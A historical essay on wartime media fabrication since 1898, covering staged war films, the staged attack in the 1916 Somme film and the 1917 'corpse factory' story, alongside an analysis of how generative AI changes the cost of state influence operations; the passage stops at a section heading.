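# Wartime media fabrication since 1898 and what it shows about AI-enabled state influence operations

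## What a wartime fabrication costs

Wartime media fabrication means creating or presenting pictures, film, sound or reports to make an audience believe something false about a war. Governments have done it, and so have film companies, to sell tickets. The practice is nearly as old as cinema. In 1898 the American company Vitagraph re-created a naval battle with model ships. In the world wars, states used newspapers, radio and newsreels, which were short films of current events shown in cinemas. Propagandists now also have generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Does that software change what it costs a state to deceive people, or only how fast a state can do it?

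The right remedies depend on how AI changes fabrication. If it only shortens the time between an event and the lie about it, older remedies may still work, provided people apply them sooner. If it lowers the cost of deceiving each person, or allows fabrication by groups that could never have run a film studio, remedies designed for a few large ministries may fall short. Much of the material comes from state influence operations, which are organised efforts by a government, or people working for it, to change what a foreign or domestic audience believes, often while hiding the source.

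### Kinds of fabrication

Staging means filming an acted or arranged scene and presenting it as a record of a real event. According to Bennett's *The Battle of Manila Bay*, an entry in a catalogue of silent films, Vitagraph filmed its version of the battle on the roof of its New York offices on 19 May 1898, using photographs of ships pasted to wood.

In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told a national radio audience that he had a secret German map showing Hitler's plans for South America. British intelligence had forged it. The historian Nicholas Cull explains in Mental Floss' *The Astounding Counterfeit Nazi Invasion Map You've Never Heard Of* that the forgers started from real German maps and redrew the borders to upset as many people as possible.

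A false caption attaches an untrue account to a genuine picture. In the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Q&A with Professor Nicholas Cull on Propaganda in the AI Age*, Cull recalls a 1901 photograph of Lizzie Van Zyl, a starving Boer girl in a British concentration camp in South Africa. The campaigner Emily Hobhouse published it as evidence of British cruelty. A pro-war minister falsely replied that the picture was taken when the girl arrived at the camp and that her mother had faced prosecution for child abuse. Cull prefers to call this re-framing, but it fits the definition of fabrication above because the minister used a real image to make people believe something untrue.

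*Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda* (Doob, 1950), a study of the diary of the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, describes a false report aimed at Italian men. Goebbels broadcast the claim that the Allies would conscript every Italian man of draft age in the areas they held. He hoped the men would flee north, where Germany could seize them as workers.

Generative AI does not add a fifth kind of fabrication. EDMO's *The First AI War*, from a European network of fact-checkers, describes a video from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran that seemed to show Israelis marching for peace, with signs in gibberish that looked like Hebrew. The video is a form of staging that uses AI instead of actors.

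These methods varied in cost. Vitagraph needed a camera, models and a roof, and the map required skilled forgers and an intelligence office, but the minister in 1901 needed only a sentence. Some wartime deception was nearly free to make more than a century before AI, which is a good reason to look beyond production for its costs.

### Open and secret propaganda

Linebarger (1946), in *A Syllabus of Psychological Warfare*, a US War Department text, calls propaganda "white" when it comes plainly from a known source and "black" when its makers conceal or falsify the source. In the First World War, the Americans covered German lines with leaflets laid out like German army postcards, on which a prisoner could tell his family that he was eating beef and white bread. Linebarger counts these as white propaganda because nobody tried to hide who had printed them. Forged ration cards, dropped by the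 million to wreck an enemy's rationing, are black propaganda. The Media Manipulation Casebook labels material of unclear origin "grey".

Both open and secret broadcasts can be true or false. Linebarger thought good propaganda worked by choosing among truths and avoided lies except in extraordinary circumstances, so fabrication is only one part of wartime persuasion, and perhaps not the largest.

A state hides its role when its name would undermine the message. By Doob's account, Goebbels used rumour-mongers to spread the idea in England that Berlin was already uninhabitable, hoping the British would decide it was no longer worth bombing. Such disguise can take a lot of work. To mislead the Russians about where Germany would attack in the summer of 1942, Goebbels's staff sent a journalist to the Eastern front and then to Lisbon, where he was to let slip false secrets while pretending to be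 drunk. They also planned to plant an article in the Turkish or Portuguese press, and had a German newspaper print a supposedly unauthorised article, which officials then made a show of suppressing. Nearly all the labour went into getting a short lie to the right people in a form they might believe.

### The cost of convincing one person

The cost of a wartime fabrication operation includes fixed costs, F, which cover whatever it needs before it produces anything, such as staff, studios and transmitters. Each item then costs m to make, so n items cost mn. Distribution costs, D, cover getting the items in front of people through cinema bookings, airtime, advertisements and networks of fake accounts.

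The last part is the expected loss of credibility. Exposure here means that somebody shows publicly that an item is false or that its source is disguised. If the probability of exposure is p, and the state loses L when people then doubt its later statements, the expected loss is pL. Doob reports that Goebbels wanted the truth told as often as possible, for practical reasons, and thought lies useful only when nobody could disprove them. The loss extends to the state's true statements. Goebbels (1941) attacked Roosevelt over the South America map in *Kreuzverhör mit Mr. Roosevelt*. The Germans were right that the map was forged, but Mental Floss recounts that Americans largely rallied behind their president despite vehement German denials.

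Dividing the total by the number of people convinced gives

cost per person convinced = (F + mn + D + pL) / (R × s)

where R is reach, the number of people who see or hear an item, and s is the share of them who believe it.

Reach is the easier of the two to find and easy to mistake for success. Gateway Journalism Review cites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, which counted about 900 million views for about 150 official Iranian accounts in the first 50 days of the 2026 war with the United States and Israel. One person can account for many views, and people don't necessarily believe what they watch. *From Panic to Policy* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that American fears of foreign propaganda may be misplaced because the link between what people watch and what they think remains unclear.

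Still, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost per person persuaded in American political campaigns. They put a video advertisement at $50 per thousand showings and assumed that it wins over five viewers in ten thousand, which makes $100 per person persuaded. To recruit people to talk to an AI chatbot, they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, and 55 people started a conversation. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents for computing. If one conversation in twenty changes a mind, as their survey experiment suggested, the chatbot costs $74 per person persuaded. Two other ways of recruiting people lowered that to $53 and $48.

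The comparison with advertisements is shaky. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot keeps all of its experimental effect in real life but an advertisement keeps only 1%, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked. At the experts' median guess of 14%, the same arithmetic gives the advertisement a cost of about $7 per person, far below the chatbot's. They also studied honest argument about domestic policy, and stronger models have appeared since. Their method and the five-cent figure still carry over to war fakes. Almost all the money went on finding an audience.

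In an illustrative example that describes no real operation, a ministry's campaign costs 100 units: 20 in fixed costs, 30 to make ten items, 40 to distribute them and 10 for the expected loss of credibility. A thousand people see the items and one in ten believes them, so each convert costs one unit. If AI cut the cost of making the items by 90%, that cost would fall from 30 to 3, but the total would fall only from 100 to 73. A 90% cut is a generous assumption. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates a saving of up to 70% on short posts, counting only the cost of making them. Even if making the items were free, the total would still be 70.

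The ministry could also spend its saving on more items, and here the assumptions start to matter a great deal.

| Illustrative case | Fixed | Making | Distribution | Credibility | Total | People convinced | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 10 items | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| With AI, 10 items | 20 | 3 | 40 | 10 | 73 | 100 | 0.73 |
| With AI, 100 items, double the reach | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
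| The same, but more items raise the risk of exposure | 20 | 30 | 40 | 48 | 138 | 200 | 0.69 |
| The same, but exposure no longer hurts | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 90 | 200 | 0.45 |
| A newcomer with AI, 10 items | 2 | 3 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 50 | 0.90 |

Releasing a hundred items and doubling the reach halves the cost per person, but each item adds to the risk of exposure. If that risk is 2% per item, the combined risk is about 18% for ten items and about 87% for a hundred. With L at 55, the credibility cost rises from 10 to 48, which brings the cost per person back up to 0.69, little better than the 0.73 that the ministry pays for ten items made with AI. If the extra items only compete for the attention of the same thousand people, the hundred items cost more per person than the original ten.

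Exposing a fabrication may hurt its maker less than it used to. Cull describes an AI-generated image of a child clutching a puppy in a rescue boat during floods in North Carolina. When supporters of President Biden pointed out that it was fake, his detractors answered that the claim it made mattered, not its origin. If audiences reason that way about war, L shrinks towards zero. Each additional lie still costs something to make, but in the ministry's case lost credibility was the larger of the two costs that grew with the number of items. Wrongdoers may even benefit from people knowing that fakes exist, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake, a gain known as the liar's dividend (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

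The newcomer in the last row is no more efficient than the ministry with AI. It pays 0.90 per person because fewer people believe a stranger. But a group with 50 units to spend can now run this operation, though it could not have run the original. EDMO describes the barrier to entry in 2025 as "nearly nonexistent", because anyone with a smartphone can produce a convincing fake in minutes. That is true of F and m, but the newcomer still has to reach an audience, so most of its spending goes to distribution.

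### Economics, speed and success

AI changes the economics of state deception if the total cost per person convinced falls substantially, if groups that could not afford an operation now can, or if the penalty for lying shrinks. A cheaper video does not by itself show that any of these has happened. Speed is measured separately, as the delay between the event an item shows or claims and the moment an audience sees it. Shortening that delay does not by itself change the economics.

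In practice, the line between speed and economics is a little blurred. "Whoever speaks the first word to the world is always right," Goebbels wrote, and he admitted the loss of Kiev as quickly as he could to avoid trailing the enemy's announcement. If he was right about first words, a shorter delay raises the share of people who believe a claim, so speed affects the economics too. Showing this in any given case takes evidence that an early lie won more believers than a late one would have, not just that it came early.

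A countermeasure has worked if it measurably changed what people believed or did, or if the fabricator stopped. Counts of debunked fakes and deleted accounts do not show this. Neither do surveys asking people whether a warning seemed helpful. Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive people rate a message rarely tracks how much it persuades anyone, and warnings are messages too. Cull gives another reason for caution, the "third-person effect", in which people who learn how a form of propaganda works tend to worry about other people's gullibility and not their own. In many older cases nobody measured belief, so we do not know whether the countermeasures worked.

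### How much is new

Cull, who teaches at the University of Southern California, thinks little of this is new. Speaking to CBC (2026), the Canadian broadcaster, on 2 April, he compared fabricated images from the war in Iran with the propaganda of the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. He said the basic position in both is "we're innocent, you're a terrible bully". He also argues that movable type, popular newspapers and radio each brought a sudden flood of persuasive material, as new platforms do now. But he thinks manipulating the public at such moments helped to bring on the Thirty Years War and both world wars.

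He does offer a new term, "frame spoiling", for social media propaganda that so disrupts the argument over a war's rights and wrongs that foreign publics come to see the whole subject as toxic. His example is the Lego-style videos that Iran put out in English in 2026. He doubts that they improved anyone's opinion of Iran, but they kept awkward claims about the United States in circulation. These videos are not fabrications, since nobody mistakes a Lego figure for battle footage, but fakes can have the same effect. A viewer who believes none of the fakes but gives up on judging the war is a success for the spoiler, yet R × s leaves that viewer out. For frame spoiling, s has to be the share who give up.

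*Airwaves to Algorithms* (Best, 2024), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, starts from the same continuity but reaches a more worried conclusion. Best argues that the core strategies have not changed since the Second World War: exploit a society's divisions, control the flow of information, and speak through voices that people trust. AI amplifies these strategies by extending their reach and precision, letting in new actors and making the content more believable, while financial incentives favour attackers over defenders. Best also sees Taiwan as a sign that effective countermeasures are possible. In the formula, Best's claims about AI mean lower F and m and higher R and s. If they all hold, the cost per person convinced should drop by far more than the 27% in the ministry's first saving.

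The claim about new actors has the most support, as the 2025 fakes suggest. The claim about believability looks weaker. Several of the fakes EDMO collected showed driverless trucks or people who vanished in mid-stride. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots did about as well as ordinary campaign videos. Video tools have improved since, so this could change.

Cull and Best disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cull himself says that AI is "exponentially increasing the flow" of political propaganda. The open question is how many more people the extra volume convinces or puts off. If a hundred fakes convince or put off about as many people as ten did, Cull's long view is the better guide and AI has mostly added speed. If the number of people affected grows nearly in proportion to the volume, Best is right to be alarmed.

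## Staged war films, 1898–1916

Film companies began faking wars almost as soon as they had cameras, years before any state had a film office. In 1897 the British correspondent Frederic Villiers was the only cameraman at the war between Greece and Turkey, but the distant views he brought home were worth very little. A friend told him about some wonderful pictures of the same war, in which a soldier cut off an old man's head and it rolled about in the foreground. The French film-maker Georges Méliès had shot them in Paris, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Early History of Faking War on Film*.

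Most fake war films from 1898 to 1916 were made because people would pay to see battles, which cameras of the time could rarely film.

### Why cameras missed the fighting

Combat was hard to film partly because of the camera, which Villiers had to fix on a tripod, focus and crank by hand at a steady pace. He joked that a cameraman would have had to ask a swordsman to step a little to the left before striking.

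War had also become harder to see. In *Filming, faking and propaganda*, a doctoral thesis on the war films of 1897 to 1902, Bottomore (2007) argues that armies had come to rely on defence and concealment and made fewer of the open attacks that a camera could have filmed. According to *Filming war, changing war* (2012), from the early cinema blog The Bioscope, long-range guns kept the two sides out of each other's sight, smokeless powder and camouflage hid the men who were firing, and snipers replaced much of the close fighting that civilians imagined. Armies also distrusted reporters and restricted where they could go.

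American film companies found the war in Cuba in 1898 expensive and difficult to film. *Commercial Warfare and the Spanish-American War*, a chapter by the film historian Charles Musser, puts the cost of one early trip by two Biograph cameramen at about $1,000. Thomas Edison's company spent less because its cameraman, William Paley, traveled on a newspaper's yacht. Paley filmed mules swimming ashore and soldiers building a road. When he tried to reach the headquarters near the front, his cart broke down and he spent a rainy night in the open with his camera, which no longer worked by morning. He and one of the Biograph cameramen came home seriously ill.

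Audiences at home wanted more exciting films than footage of mules. *Receptions of War* quotes an American writer who imagined a filmed duel between two warships, shown "before wildly enthusiastic audiences from Boston to San Francisco". Nobody had yet made such a film. By May 1898 at least seven New York theatres were showing moving pictures, more than ever before, and exhibitors were calling their projectors "wargraphs" and "warscopes".

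### Naval battles in a tray of water

The cheapest way to fake war footage was to relabel an existing film. When the battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, Biograph had no film of the ship. It took its film of two other battleships, the Iowa and the Massachusetts, renamed it "Battleships 'Maine' and 'Iowa'" and advertised it widely. A Chicago audience shouted for fifteen minutes when it was shown. A rival company filmed the Maine's sister ship and passed it off as the Maine.

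Vitagraph's two young owners, J. Stuart Blackton and Albert E. Smith, went further and filmed their own Battle of Manila Bay on the roof. Bennett dates the filming to 19 May 1898, but that may be the day they bought supplies, since their accounts for that date list two books about the navy, gunpowder and film stock. Either way, the film cannot have been ready sooner than 18 days after the American victory on 1 May.

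The partners badly needed the Manila film. They had only just started working in theatres, showing $87 worth of Paley's war films for $47.50 a week. According to Charles Musser, the Manila film and others of their own helped them get bookings in better theatres. They refused to sell copies of the fake Manila film, because theatre managers hired them for pictures that nobody else had. When they ran short of cash, they sold pirated copies of Paley's genuine films at seven dollars each, and Edison sued them.

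In his memoirs Smith described how he and Blackton made a second film, The Battle of Santiago Bay. They bought large photographs of warships from street vendors, cut them out and nailed them to strips of wood. The ships stood in an inch of water in a canvas-covered frame on a table. Threads pulled them along, and Blackton, hidden behind the table, set off three pinches of gunpowder for each ship with a burning wire. Mrs Blackton made the battle smoke with a cigarette, and an office boy helped with a cigar. The poor lenses of the day hid the joins, and the film lasted only two minutes. Smith recalled that it played to full houses for several weeks and that he felt less remorse than he had expected.

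Smith is not a reliable witness. The props in his account of the battle of Santiago, which took place off Cuba in July, are the same as those Bennett lists for Manila Bay, and Smithsonian Magazine tells the story as a response to the victory in the Philippines. Smith may have confused two films. McKernan (1999), in *The Boer War (1899-1902)*, a catalogue of films in the British national archive, calls his claim to have filmed that war "quite false". His claim of full houses is also open to some doubt.

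Edward Amet of Waukegan, Illinois, staged naval battles more skillfully. Refused permission to go to Cuba, he used photographs and plans to build metal models of the ships at one-seventieth of full size, and floated them in a 24-foot tank in his yard. He fired their guns with blasting caps controlled from an electrical switchboard. According to Lake County History, underwater jets and a large fan made the waves. He filmed his own version of the Battle of Santiago Bay this way, as well as the American bombardment of the Cuban port of Matanzas.

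Amet advertised the Matanzas film in a trade paper on 2 July 1898, about two months after the bombardment. He credited the pictures to a new telescopic lens that worked at very long range, and said he had cut 600 feet of film down to the best 100. He made up the lens story to explain pictures that could not have been taken. He charged $30, or 30 cents a foot, when Edison sold film at 20 cents a foot.

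The Philadelphia producer Sigmund Lubin undercut Edison's price. In late June 1898 he was offering four battle films "Just Received from the Battlefield", including one of the capture of a Spanish fort near Santiago. American troops did not storm the forts outside the city until 1 July, so he seems to have offered the film before the capture took place.

Distribution is the largest cost in most modern influence campaigns, but it earned these companies money because theatres paid for the films and audiences paid the theatres. The films could be made on a roof or in a back yard. Exposure did little harm, because a film company had no official statements that people might stop believing. Film histories often repeat that the Spanish government bought Amet's film for its military archives, thinking it genuine, but Smithsonian Magazine has the story only third-hand, and it sounds too good to be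 true. By 1911, when Amet showed his war films at the opening of a US naval training station, everybody knew he had used models.

The film industry was not especially slow either. *The Film Industry Achieves Modest Stability*, from the same history by Charles Musser, describes how Vitagraph filmed New York's September 1899 parade for Admiral Dewey, the victor of Manila Bay, and had it on a theatre screen five hours later. Real films of nearby events could reach an audience the same evening. Distance caused the long delays, and faking the footage avoided them.

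### The Boer War on a golf course

Distance mattered even more in the Boer War, which began in October 1899. Condon describes a Dublin newspaper projecting war telegrams onto the wall of its offices from 13 October, two days after the Boers invaded Natal. Film had to come home by ship, so people knew what had happened long before they could see it on screen.

By McKernan's count, eight British cameramen went to the Boer War. They mostly sent back footage of camps, marches and departing trains. Two of them worked for Robert Paul, a London producer, and neither filmed a battle. In 1899 Paul staged seven scenes of his own. According to *Surprising a Picket*, a page in the British Film Institute's online archive, he filmed them on the golf links next to his studio in Muswell Hill. A former officer of Cecil Rhodes's forces supervised the fighting.

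Whether Paul was deceiving anybody is debatable. In 1936 he said that he had issued the films to showmen "for what they were", and added, "I cannot vouch for the descriptions applied to them by the showmen". BFI's *Nurses Attending the Wounded* treats the remark as important, and it is, although Paul may have improved the story over the intervening 37 years. Films then had no on-screen titles, so audiences relied on the projectionist, or the programme he handed out, to tell them what they were looking at. The same reel could therefore be presented as a re-enactment in one hall and as real footage in the next.

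Mitchell and Kenyon, a firm in the north of England, filmed its staged battles around Blackburn. In Winning the V.C., a cavalryman rescues a wounded gunner. The firm created two explosions for the film by scratching the coating off the negative, according to BFI's *Winning the V.C*. In Shelling the Red Cross, a Boer creeps out from behind a hospital tent and throws a bomb at it, and the nurse is among the casualties. No ministry asked for this picture of an enemy war crime; the firm made it because it expected audiences to like it.

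In April 1900 the Edison company copyrighted a set of staged Boer War battles filmed at West Orange, New Jersey. The company favored neither side. In one film Highlanders overrun a Boer battery, and in another the Boers drive off British lancers and wave a flag over the field.

These films were short and fairly cheap. In December 1900, a dealer advertised one British maker's films in The Optical Magic Lantern Journal at a shilling a foot. At that rate, the 58 feet of Winning the V.C. would have cost a showman just under three pounds, and he could show it until it wore out.

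Some of the cameramen who did reach South Africa staged scenes there. Joseph Rosenthal, filming for the Warwick Trading Company, got a group of cavalry to act out a skirmish near Kimberley. William Dickson of Biograph put British soldiers into Boer uniforms, and had the commander-in-chief, Lord Roberts, move his table out into the sun. Bottomore calls such work "arranged actuality", meaning real troops in the real war zone with the action set up for the camera. He reserves "fake" for re-enactments made elsewhere by other people, such as the golf-course films. The distinction is useful, but viewers could not have drawn it from the screen, and Rosenthal's film was probably more misleading than the golf-course films because it showed real soldiers in South Africa.

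The film trade knew that some war films were staged. In March 1900 a reader asked The Optical Magic Lantern Journal how to tell real war films from sham ones, and the editor recommended common sense. He had heard of a film of a hand-to-hand fight between Boers and British in which gentlemen in tall hats, with ladies, occasionally appeared at the edge of the picture, looking on. He also warned against films in which soldiers fired from behind earthworks of neatly arranged straw. People have caught most staged pictures since then the same way, by looking for things that could not be there.

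The British Film Institute warns against assuming that staged war films fooled ordinary viewers. Its best evidence comes from the Poly Concerts, where audiences saw many kinds of Boer War film. BFI's *A Skirmish with the Boers near Kimberley* reports that they booed and cheered depending on who was on the screen, regardless of how the film was made. Bottomore, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, thinks a few people may have taken Méliès's 1897 scenes for genuine, especially if the showman told them so, while others had doubts. One journalist at the time called the scenes "wonderfully realistic" and also artistically made.

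So a full house is weak evidence of belief, and nobody asked audiences what they thought. Some people were deceived, some enjoyed a patriotic play, and others may not have cared much whether the film was real. The evidence about their tastes is also mixed. The Bioscope's *The Biograph in Battle* (2009) holds that audiences most wanted the real war, but the American Social History Project's *Advance of Kansas Volunteers at Caloocan* reports that battles of the Philippine War re-created in rural New York and New Jersey proved more popular than genuine footage. McKernan mentions both a public demand for pictures and disappointment at how little happened in them. Audiences probably wanted genuine footage of action that cameras could not capture.

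Filmmakers were still staging battles when the First World War broke out. Motion Picture Magazine (1914) reported that a staged battle in New Jersey had cost more than $2,000, most of it for soldiers, costumes and ammunition. That battle was sold as drama, but others were not. American trade papers frequently warned exhibitors about the risks of showing fake war films, according to the blog Shooting the Great War (2018). The blog also describes an infantry attack that the American cameraman Albert Dawson staged with German soldiers on the Western Front around February 1915.

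### The Battle of the Somme

Eighteen months later the British army, like Villiers in 1897, had footage of a great battle but none of the fighting.

In 1915 the government in effect sold the film rights to the Western Front to a small group of commercial news companies (Nicholas Hiley, *The Battle of the Somme (film)*, 1914-1918-online, 2015). The War Office allowed only two cameramen for the entire British front, though any one of these companies would have sent a dozen to a big horse race. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme offensive, Geoffrey Malins filmed a huge mine exploding under the German lines and then the infantry advancing in the distance. John McDowell also filmed the attack and, according to an official report, risked machine-gun fire as he tried to follow the infantry across no man's land.

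Malins and McDowell brought two and a quarter hours of negative back to London on 10 July. The producer Charles Urban thought it good enough for a single long film that would build up to the moment when the infantry left the trenches. But Malins had filmed that moment from too far away, and McDowell's shots of it were apparently unusable. Hiley concludes that Malins went back to France and filmed the attack again at a school for trench-mortar crews, well behind the lines, with soldiers climbing out of a trench and some of them falling. This must have happened within about a month, because newspapers were reviewing the scene by 11 August.

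*The Battle of the Somme* opened at 34 London cinemas on 21 August 1916, 51 days after the attack began, while the battle was still going on. The film runs for over an hour. Staged shots fill little more than a minute, under 2%, while shots of real dead and wounded men last more than ten minutes.

The film's audience was enormous, but estimates differ. 1914-1918-online gives Hiley's estimate of a million Londoners in the first week, and probably more than 10 million people at 2,000 cinemas in the first six weeks of general release. The Institute of Historical Research repeats another common figure, 20 million, and The Bioscope (2009) says that more than half the population saw the film, which is about the same number. Hiley's figure is safer because it comes with a period and a number of cinemas, and the two are plausible together, since 10 million works out at 5,000 visits per cinema. The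 larger figure could still be right for a longer run, or if it counts repeat visits, but it usually comes without a date or a method.

Hiley gives no budget or takings, so the cost per viewer cannot be calculated from his account, but the main expenses are clear enough. Two cameramen made the whole record with a few thousand feet of film. The fake minute required a second trip, a practice trench and some soldiers who were already in France. Audiences bought tickets, as they had for Vitagraph's film made with gunpowder.

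### The minute that people praised

Reviewers singled out the staged attack for praise. The Times found "nothing more stirring" than the infantry rushing over the parapet, some falling before they had cleared their own wire. The Illustrated London News ranked the sequence among the most wonderful ever shown on a screen. In Manchester the audience cheered as the men went over, then fell silent when a body slid back into the trench. *The Somme Film* (Peacock 2020, first published in 1985) collects these reactions, along with a conversation that The Sphere, a magazine, said had been heard on the London Underground in September 1916. Asked whether the pictures were faked, a man replied that "they couldn't fake 'em" because "you see 'em fall".

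He had it backwards, but his reasoning was natural. The genuine footage shows the attack as a line of distant figures. The staged minute put the viewer a few yards behind men who seemed to be dying, and no earlier official film had shown anything like it. It also matched what people already thought an attack looked like, while genuine footage, as Villiers had found, tended to disappoint.

Well-placed people believed it too. Frances Stevenson, secretary to the war minister David Lloyd George, saw the film privately and described "the sortie from the trench, and the falling in the barbed wire" as things the army really had to go through. The Dean of Durham protested in The Times that crowds were feasting their eyes on the death of British soldiers. His complaint assumed the deaths were real, and most of those in the film were. George V saw the film at Windsor on 2 September. History Ireland's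 *The Battle of the Somme* reports that he thought the public should see it to learn "what war means".

A few people had doubts at the time. Seven hundred officer cadets saw the film, as did wounded soldiers in Huddersfield. Peacock is sure that some of them must have noticed something, and suspects that wartime censorship kept it out of print. This is a guess, but there is some slight evidence for it. In 1920 a weekly paper recalled that many people at the first showings had suspected, correctly, that some scenes were shot behind the lines in places "such as Army Schools". When a second film, about the fighting on the Ancre, came out in January 1917, a Yorkshire newspaper told readers that it contained nothing "made-up", probably because people had been asking.

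### How the staging came out

In May 1922 a group of distinguished soldiers who had fought in the war watched the film and correctly condemned the attack scene as fake. But one of them said that the surroundings of the mine explosion did "not appear genuine", although Malins had filmed the real explosion.

The evidence that the attack scene in *The Battle of the Somme* (1916) was staged is mostly visible on screen. Futility Closet (2014) summarises the fullest study of it, *A wonderful idea of the fighting* (1993), by Smither, who looked after the film archive at the Imperial War Museum. The men are not carrying the heavy equipment of a real attack, and the grass is oddly lush for a battlefield. The trench is open to snipers and has no protection against shells. Above all, the camera stands where German fire would have killed the cameraman.

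Peacock also argues from the timing that Malins, the only cameraman on that division's front, could not have filmed both the mine and the infantry attack. Malins filmed the mine at 7.20 in the morning from a position ahead of the British line. The infantry attacked ten minutes later, and the film shows them from behind.

Peacock notes that a 1978 book by the film historian Kevin Brownlow had identified a witness to the filming at the mortar school. Futility Closet adds that another cameraman recalled coming across one of the men who had played dead for Malins, far from any fighting. Malins never admitted the staging. The Times reported in September 1916 that he had filmed the leap from the trenches on 1 July, and his 1920 memoir, *How I Filmed the War*, left readers with the same impression.

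People had to expose the scene repeatedly. Officers did it in 1922 and Brownlow in 1978. In 1983 British television announced that it was revealing "for the first time" that parts of the film were fake, a claim Peacock called preposterous. Between these exposures, one writer after another accepted the attack as real. Ten million people had seen the film in six weeks, while the officers' verdict went into a museum's files. To work as a remedy, exposure has to reach roughly the same audience as the film, and in this case it did not come close.

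### Is a minute enough to deceive?

Hiley thinks *The Battle of the Somme* (1916) is a fundamentally honest record. He argues that some staging was almost unavoidable with only two cameramen, and that a modern television documentary of the same length would contain more. Somme100 FILM's *Sounding the Somme* (2016), a fact sheet based on an interview with Smither, reports that researchers believe the film-makers meant to illustrate what going over the top was like, not to mislead. The attack and the deaths did happen, unlike the event shown in *Shelling the Red Cross*. Despite the staging, UNESCO put the film on its register of important historical documents.

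However, the length of the staged scene in *The Battle of the Somme* is a poor measure of its effect. That one minute was the film's climax, and people remembered it and cited it as proof that the rest was real. If the aim was only to illustrate the attack, the scene could have been captioned as staged. Instead, when The Times credited Malins with filming it on the day of the attack, the mistake was allowed to stand.

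The one-minute figure also covers only the acted attack. George Ashurst, a soldier in the Lancashire Fusiliers, remembered a photographer asking his unit to come out of a dug-out some days before 1 July and pose as if about to go over the top, for a tot of rum and a packet of cigarettes each. Peacock thinks this may be the film's famous shot of men fixing bayonets on the morning of the attack, but Ashurst doesn't mention a film camera, so this is uncertain. If the shot was taken then, the film also contains some of Bottomore's arranged actuality, with real soldiers filmed in a real trench days before the attack.

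Judged by what viewers came to believe, the staging misled them much more about the film than about the war. They wrongly believed that a camera had recorded these particular men dying on 1 July, but they were right that British infantry had climbed out of their trenches that morning and been shot down.

If *The Battle of the Somme* (1916) deceived anyone about the battle, it was probably by making the first day look survivable. A York newspaper reported two or three men falling in the first few yards of the staged attack and described the scene as shockingly real. The British army lost about 57,000 men killed, wounded or missing on that day, 1 July 1916. The film's ten minutes of genuine dead and wounded conveyed some of this, but the staged scene, which people took for the attack itself, was far less deadly than the real one.

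## The corpse factory story of 1917 and later disbelief

Eight months after the film *The Battle of the Somme* opened in London, The Times and the Daily Mail falsely reported that the German army was boiling down its own dead soldiers for oil and pig feed. The story took only a few paragraphs of translation, with no filming or staging, and it spread around the world within days. The British government disowned it in 1925. Some historians argue that the hoax did the most harm in the next war, when people who remembered it refused to believe reports of the Holocaust.

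### Britain's propaganda offices

Britain entered the war in 1914 without an official propaganda organisation. Badsey's encyclopedia article *Propaganda* (2014) explains that the government soon set up a secret one called Wellington House, which tried mainly to influence opinion abroad, especially in the United States. It often backed books and pamphlets by private authors, so historians still struggle to tell which ones the state supported. In early 1917 it became part of a new Department of Information under the novelist John Buchan, while the War Office kept its own propaganda branch, MI7.

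Neander's history of the affair, *The German Corpse Factory* (2013), shows how closely the press and the new department overlapped. Lord Northcliffe, who owned The Times and the Daily Mail, sat on the department's advisory committee. The general manager of the Reuters news agency ran the department's news division without pay.

The public already had reason to think badly of the German army. In May 1915 a committee under Lord Bryce, a former ambassador to Washington, published the Bryce Report, which collected witnesses' accounts of German atrocities in Belgium. Neander and Marlin (2010), in *Media and Propaganda*, place the report early in a British effort to demonise Germans, but part of it was true. German troops committed war crimes in Belgium and France in August and September 1914. Mosley (2002), in *'Frightful Crimes'*, a thesis on the British press and the Holocaust, cites later research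 by the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer that confirmed some of the atrocity stories. Others were invented, and by 1917 British readers had heard both kinds, often from the same sources.

### From horses to soldiers

On 10 April 1917 the daily Berliner Lokal-Anzeiger printed a report by the war correspondent Karl Rosner from the front north of Reims. In nine lines near the end of a column, Rosner mentioned passing a *Kadaververwertungsanstalt* that smelled of boiling glue. The word means a plant for processing carcasses, and a German reader would have taken *Kadaver* here to mean dead animals. The plant turned their fat into lubricating oil and ground the rest into pig feed and fertiliser.

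Two journalists in London, Frederic William Wile of the Daily Mail and J. E. Mackenzie of The Times, searched German newspapers for damaging material. On 16 April both papers printed translations on page seven that rendered *Kadaver* as "corpse". The Times also mistranslated *Leim*, which means glue, as lime. Glue might have made readers think of old horses, whereas armies spread quicklime on the dead. Lime-burning does not produce the smell Rosner described, and French newspapers mistranslated the phrase in ways that made more sense. Le Matin described somebody slaking quicklime, and Le Temps described burning flesh.

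Neander calls the mistranslation of *Kadaver* a deliberate slander. Wile and Mackenzie had both lived in Berlin for years as correspondents. On 12 April the Frankfurter Zeitung, which they read for their work, had reported that the plant processed horses and slaughterhouse waste. That issue may not have reached them before they went to press, but they never corrected the story. The War Office later defended the translation with German dictionaries and anatomy books in which *Kadaver* meant a human body. The word could have that meaning, but the Frankfurter Zeitung had already made clear what it meant here.

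On 17 April both papers printed a much longer version. The main part, from the Belgian exile press, described a factory near Gerolstein, in Germany near the Belgian border. *100 years of Fake News* (Clarke, 2017) quotes the details that made it sound like an eyewitness report. Workers in oilskin overalls and masks with mica eyepieces pushed bundles of bodies onto a moving chain of hooks. The chain carried them through a disinfecting bath and a drying chamber to a cauldron, where steam broke them down over six to eight hours. The papers printed Rosner's report before this account and followed it with a rumour that an American consul had confirmed that the Germans were making explosives from corpses. Each item seemed to support the others, but only Rosner's had a named author, and he was writing about animals.

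The translator of the Belgian story seems to have been in a hurry. The translation gives the width of the site as 110 feet instead of about 330, turns a sick-bay into a sanatorium, and describes the staff as virtual prisoners, a detail missing from the French text.

### What it cost and how far it went

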